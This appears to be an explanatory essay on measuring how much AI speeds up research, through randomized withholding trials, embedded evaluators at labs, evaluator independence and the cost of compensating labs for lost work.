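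METR's survey in early 2026 is the best available evidence on the price of giving up AI. The median respondent among its 349 technical workers would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. For someone earning $200,000 a year, that is about $4,800, which a funder could easily afford. But METR considers this evidence weak. It had Claude estimate people's salaries from their employer and location, and the answers varied widely, with some people offering more than their whole salary. People also often demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it.

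The variation is a bigger problem for a trial than the median. For example, a third of researchers might have an uplift of 2 and want 10% of their salary as compensation for going without AI, a third might have an uplift of 4 and want 30%, and a third might have an uplift of 10 and want 100%. An offer of 30% would attract everyone except the people with an uplift of 10, so the trial would measure an average uplift of 3 when the true average is 5.3. Raising the offer to 100% would fix this, but most people would then get far more than they asked for.

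METR suggests taking people's AI away for a month with some probability, instead of asking a hypothetical question. One way is to have each person name the lowest payment they would accept to give up AI for the month, and then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as their price, they receive the offer and give up AI; otherwise they keep AI and get nothing. People have no reason to lie about their price, because it affects only whether they are paid, not how much.

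The draw would also reduce the selection effect. If offers ranged evenly from zero to twice a month's salary, someone who asked for 29% would have an 85% chance of going without AI, and someone who asked for 180% would have a 10% chance. The analyst could then count the results of the few reluctant people who did go without AI ten times as heavily. This would make the estimate noisier, and it can't help with people who refuse at any price. So higher pay can probably solve much of the refusal problem, but METR's flat rate is a poor way to do it.

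Assigning everyone the same fixed tasks would be a simpler way to prevent participants from holding tasks back. METR lists this among its options for a redesign, along with shorter, more intense trials that may pay more.

### Lessons from a biology trial

A large trial in biology suggests that money isn't the main obstacle. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks, including steps toward reconstructing a virus. AI seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed the three core tasks.

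METR published the personal conclusions of a researcher who helped run a trial involving 153 people. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark cost, but it kept a team of four busy for more than a year. Designing tasks, getting ethics approval and managing the participants took skilled operations staff, and the researcher had more trouble finding them than finding money. A funder who wants an ongoing trial of AI research would therefore do better to support a permanent team than to pay for one study at a time.

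The trial was also too slow for the labs' release schedules. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The researcher proposes running trials separately from releases, about twice a year, and using the results to check the cheaper tests that labs run on every model. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model adds little to it once participants have been recruited. Another option is a continuous trial that recruits new people as new models appear, which is close to a withholding program run entirely outside the labs.

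This plan assumes that a company can still correct its decision when the results arrive. In biology, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released. But it can't undo six months of accelerated research, so a slow trial would be less useful for warning of a feedback loop than for checking whether the lab's other estimates were accurate.

Experienced AI researchers would also cost more than biology novices. Paskov and colleagues describe the same problem in law, where one study recruited law students because practicing lawyers' time was too expensive. A hundred AI researchers at $300 an hour would cost $4.8 million a month in pay alone. Existing funders could afford that, since the nonprofit METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page. But many of the most suitable people already work at frontier labs.

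### Small trials for every new model

One proposal is to run small repeated trials, which would cost far less. Every few months, organizers would collect about 50 economically valuable tasks, each taking about an hour with AI, and pay engineers to do them with the latest model. The 50 hours of work would cost roughly $10,000 per model. Experts in AI research might cost ten times as much. Different people would have to do the tasks each time, because anyone who had seen a task before would be faster at it.

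The price is so low because it doesn't include paying anyone to work without AI. The organizers would estimate how long tasks take without AI or use old records, which cover tasks that matter less now and that AI can often do alone. With an uplift of 9, measuring those times anew would take 450 hours and cost another $90,000 at the same rate. METR has pointed out that trials may keep getting more expensive as AI widens the gap between how long tasks take with and without it.

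Even at $100,000 per model, the trial would be cheap for the information it provides. If the tasks were as noisy as those in METR's first trial, doing 50 with AI and 50 without would measure an uplift of 9 as somewhere between 7 and 11.5. A bigger concern is that the trial would overstate how much AI helps with other work, because its tasks are short, valuable and easy to grade, and labs train their models on that kind of work.

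Paskov and colleagues collected nine remedies from people who run such studies, and several would improve small trials. A shared library of tasks would let organizations split the cost of writing them. Researchers running different trials could agree on which tools the group without AI may keep, since even ordinary editors now include some AI. They could also measure how skilled participants are with AI and train them if necessary, because one interviewee expected complete novices to gain little from it. They could have AI agents check the tasks for flaws before paying people to do them.

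Their interviewees also suggested ways to deal with cheating. Organizers could monitor the group without AI, give it laptops that block AI tools, or schedule the two groups at different times. After the study, they could offer an amnesty, letting people admit to using AI without penalty, and drop the affected data. METR needed screen recordings to find the cheaters in its first trial, and an amnesty might reveal some that recordings miss.

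### What outside results say about a lab

Outside trials can show whether each new model helps people more than the last, which kinds of work it helps with and whether people judge its effect correctly. Anyone can check the methods, and several groups can repeat the trial. If outsiders doing realistic AI research had an uplift of only 1.5, people could reasonably doubt a lab's claim of 12.

An outside result wouldn't refute the claim, because the lab's staff may have better models. If a lab's internal model makes people 1.8 times as productive as its best released model does, as in METR's comparison of two Anthropic models, then a fivefold uplift outside the lab could be ninefold inside it. Lab staff also have more chips, more agents, tools built around their own code, and colleagues who use AI heavily. Fixed tasks lasting an hour can't measure how much faster a month-long project goes, or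 how long the project waits for computing power.

A different mix of work can change the uplift just as much. Suppose an outside trial finds that AI speeds up coding by a factor of 10 and planning experiments by a factor of 2. If a lab's work would be 80% coding and 20% planning when done by hand, its uplift is 5.6. If the split would be even, its uplift is 3.3. The lab could help by publishing how its researchers divide their time, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. It would still have to assume that AI speeds up each kind of work as much for its staff as for outsiders.

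A lab could test that assumption by having its own staff do the outside trial's tasks. If 50 of the tasks took nine hours each without AI, they would take 450 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. That is far less time than the lab would lose to a withholding program, and it would get a comparison using its own people and internal models. But the tasks would still be somebody else's, and only a trial on the lab's real projects can show how much AI speeds up that work.

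### Embedding evaluators in the lab

The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic have the kind of access they would need to run such a trial. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported in October that six people from METR were working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators, and the company was in early talks with Hugging Face.

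Anthropic wants these evaluators to monitor its research, verify safety practices and report incidents. Running an experiment on its staff would go further, but evaluators who are already there could run one. They could do the job that the draft law gave to an auditor and stop managers from quietly changing the comparison.

This needn't take many people. In the earlier example, a lab with 1,000 researchers and a withheld share of 1% finishes about 120 projects a year without AI. If the evaluators compared these with 120 similar projects done with AI and spent two days on each of the 240, they would need about two full-time staff. The lab would lose as much of its lead as if it ran the trial itself, because its own researchers would still be working without AI.

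The best reason to prefer lab staff to outside participants is to keep unreleased models confidential. METR (2026) restricts information about a lab's nonpublic models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them only by code names. It couldn't do that in a trial with 57 outside developers, because everyone who used the model would learn what it could do, whereas lab staff already know. The evaluators would need to see which model people used and how long the work took, but wouldn't need unrestricted use of the model.

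### Secrecy and independence

Labs worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence. The safeguards under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The worry has some basis, since METR's updates describe two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

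A withholding trial would add to the problem, because its list of tasks would show what the lab is working on. But the evaluators could do most of their checking without publishing the list. Paskov and colleagues recommend tiered access, in which different audiences get different levels of detail. The public might see a broad range for the uplift, a regulator might see the exact figure and the number of exempted projects, and a few security-cleared reviewers might see the tasks.

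Barring evaluators from moving between labs would make the results harder to compare. Each lab would need its own team, and the teams would have to agree in advance on how to choose tasks, count hours and define "without AI". That is manageable, and a shared protocol might be better than one team's habits.

The harder problem is that the lab can still end the trial or suppress its result. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the labs. The point about authority is correct for a withholding program, since no embedded evaluator could make Anthropic's managers continue it. An evaluator could make ending it more embarrassing, but only if a contract guaranteed the right to announce that the trial had stopped. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic kept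 the power to require some redactions from the METR team. The contract for an uplift trial would have to exclude the main result from that power.

The evaluators' funding also raises doubts about their independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations, called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many of its members have close ties to the industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of AI safety research. The head of one member organization, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

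Such ties matter less for a randomized trial than for most evaluations. METR's view that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration was a judgment, so readers have to trust the people who made it. The people running a trial have less room to favor either side if the protocol is public, the task list is fixed in advance and others can verify the random draw. They would still make some judgments, such as which exemptions to allow, but a second organization could review those.

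Under Anthropic's own rule, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it. Yet it is paying its evaluator, Accenture (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), and it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. Accenture is big enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it would still have a reason to please Anthropic as a customer. Pooled funding would fix that fairly easily, because two evaluators at each lab would cost very little by the industry's standards.

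### Why a salary isn't enough

Compensating the lab for its lost research costs much more than paying evaluators. If a funder paid the salary of every researcher who works without AI, the lab would get their work for free, but at an uplift of 9 it would still lose eight-ninths of what each of them produces with AI.

Suppose the researcher costs the lab $1 million a year. If the work done with AI is worth $5 million to the lab, losing eight-ninths of it costs about $4.4 million, and the salary covers less than a quarter of that. The salary would cover the whole loss only if the work were worth $1.125 million or less, which seems unlikely at a company whose researchers use billions of dollars' worth of chips.

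The lab probably couldn't make up for the lost work by spending the $1 million on another researcher. A new researcher with AI would produce nine units of work, more than the eight the lab lost, but if equally good people were available at that price, the lab would probably have hired them already, since their work is worth more than they cost. The lab is short of such people, and a refund doesn't increase the supply. Recruiting and training them also takes months, during which the lab falls behind.

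A bonus of 29% of salary might persuade some researchers to give up AI, and for ten people on $1 million each it would cost only $2.9 million a year. But it would not compensate the lab for its lost work. Employers, not employees, get most of the benefit of AI, which is why METR considers its survey answers weak evidence of AI's value. METR suggests asking employers for their price, which is also the relevant price for a withholding program.

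### What full compensation would take

The two-lab game gives a rough idea of that price. A grant that the lab receives only while it continues the experiment works like the fine in a law, so it must cover the gap between R and V − D.

In the earlier example of two level labs with a 5% program, V − D was 1 point and R was 2.5 to 3, so the grant has to exceed the difference of 1.5 to 2 points. At the $130 million a point used earlier to estimate a fine, that is about $200 million to $260 million a year for each lab. The salaries of the 50 researchers without AI would total $50 million.

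With a withheld share of 1%, R was only about half a point and the lab needed no grant. But if the results were worth no more to the lab than the direct loss, perhaps because outsiders got most of the benefit, it would need about $65 million a year, nearly as much as METR raised in commitments in six months. A large foundation or a government could pay that. However, these values are invented, and a lab negotiating with a funder would have good reason to ask for more.

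Paying every lab at once wouldn't reduce the grant each one needs. In the game, a lab that stops the experiment while its rivals continue still gains on them, so each grant has to be big enough to outweigh that gain. If the race gets closer to its end, R rises for all the labs while the funder's budget stays the same.

Chips would be better compensation than cash because they can directly replace some of the lost progress. If labor and computing power matter equally to research, a lab with an uplift of 9 could make up for a 5% program with 4.7% more research chips, or for a 1% program with 0.9% more. For a lab that spends $10 billion a year on research computing, this would cost $470 million or $90 million a year. A government with its own data centers could lend the capacity, but voters may dislike giving such a valuable resource to some of the richest companies in the world, even if the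 results are useful.

Most funders of such a program would also want to publish the results, and the lab might ask for more money in return. The two could agree to delay publication by six months, but by then the results would no longer describe the lab's newest models.
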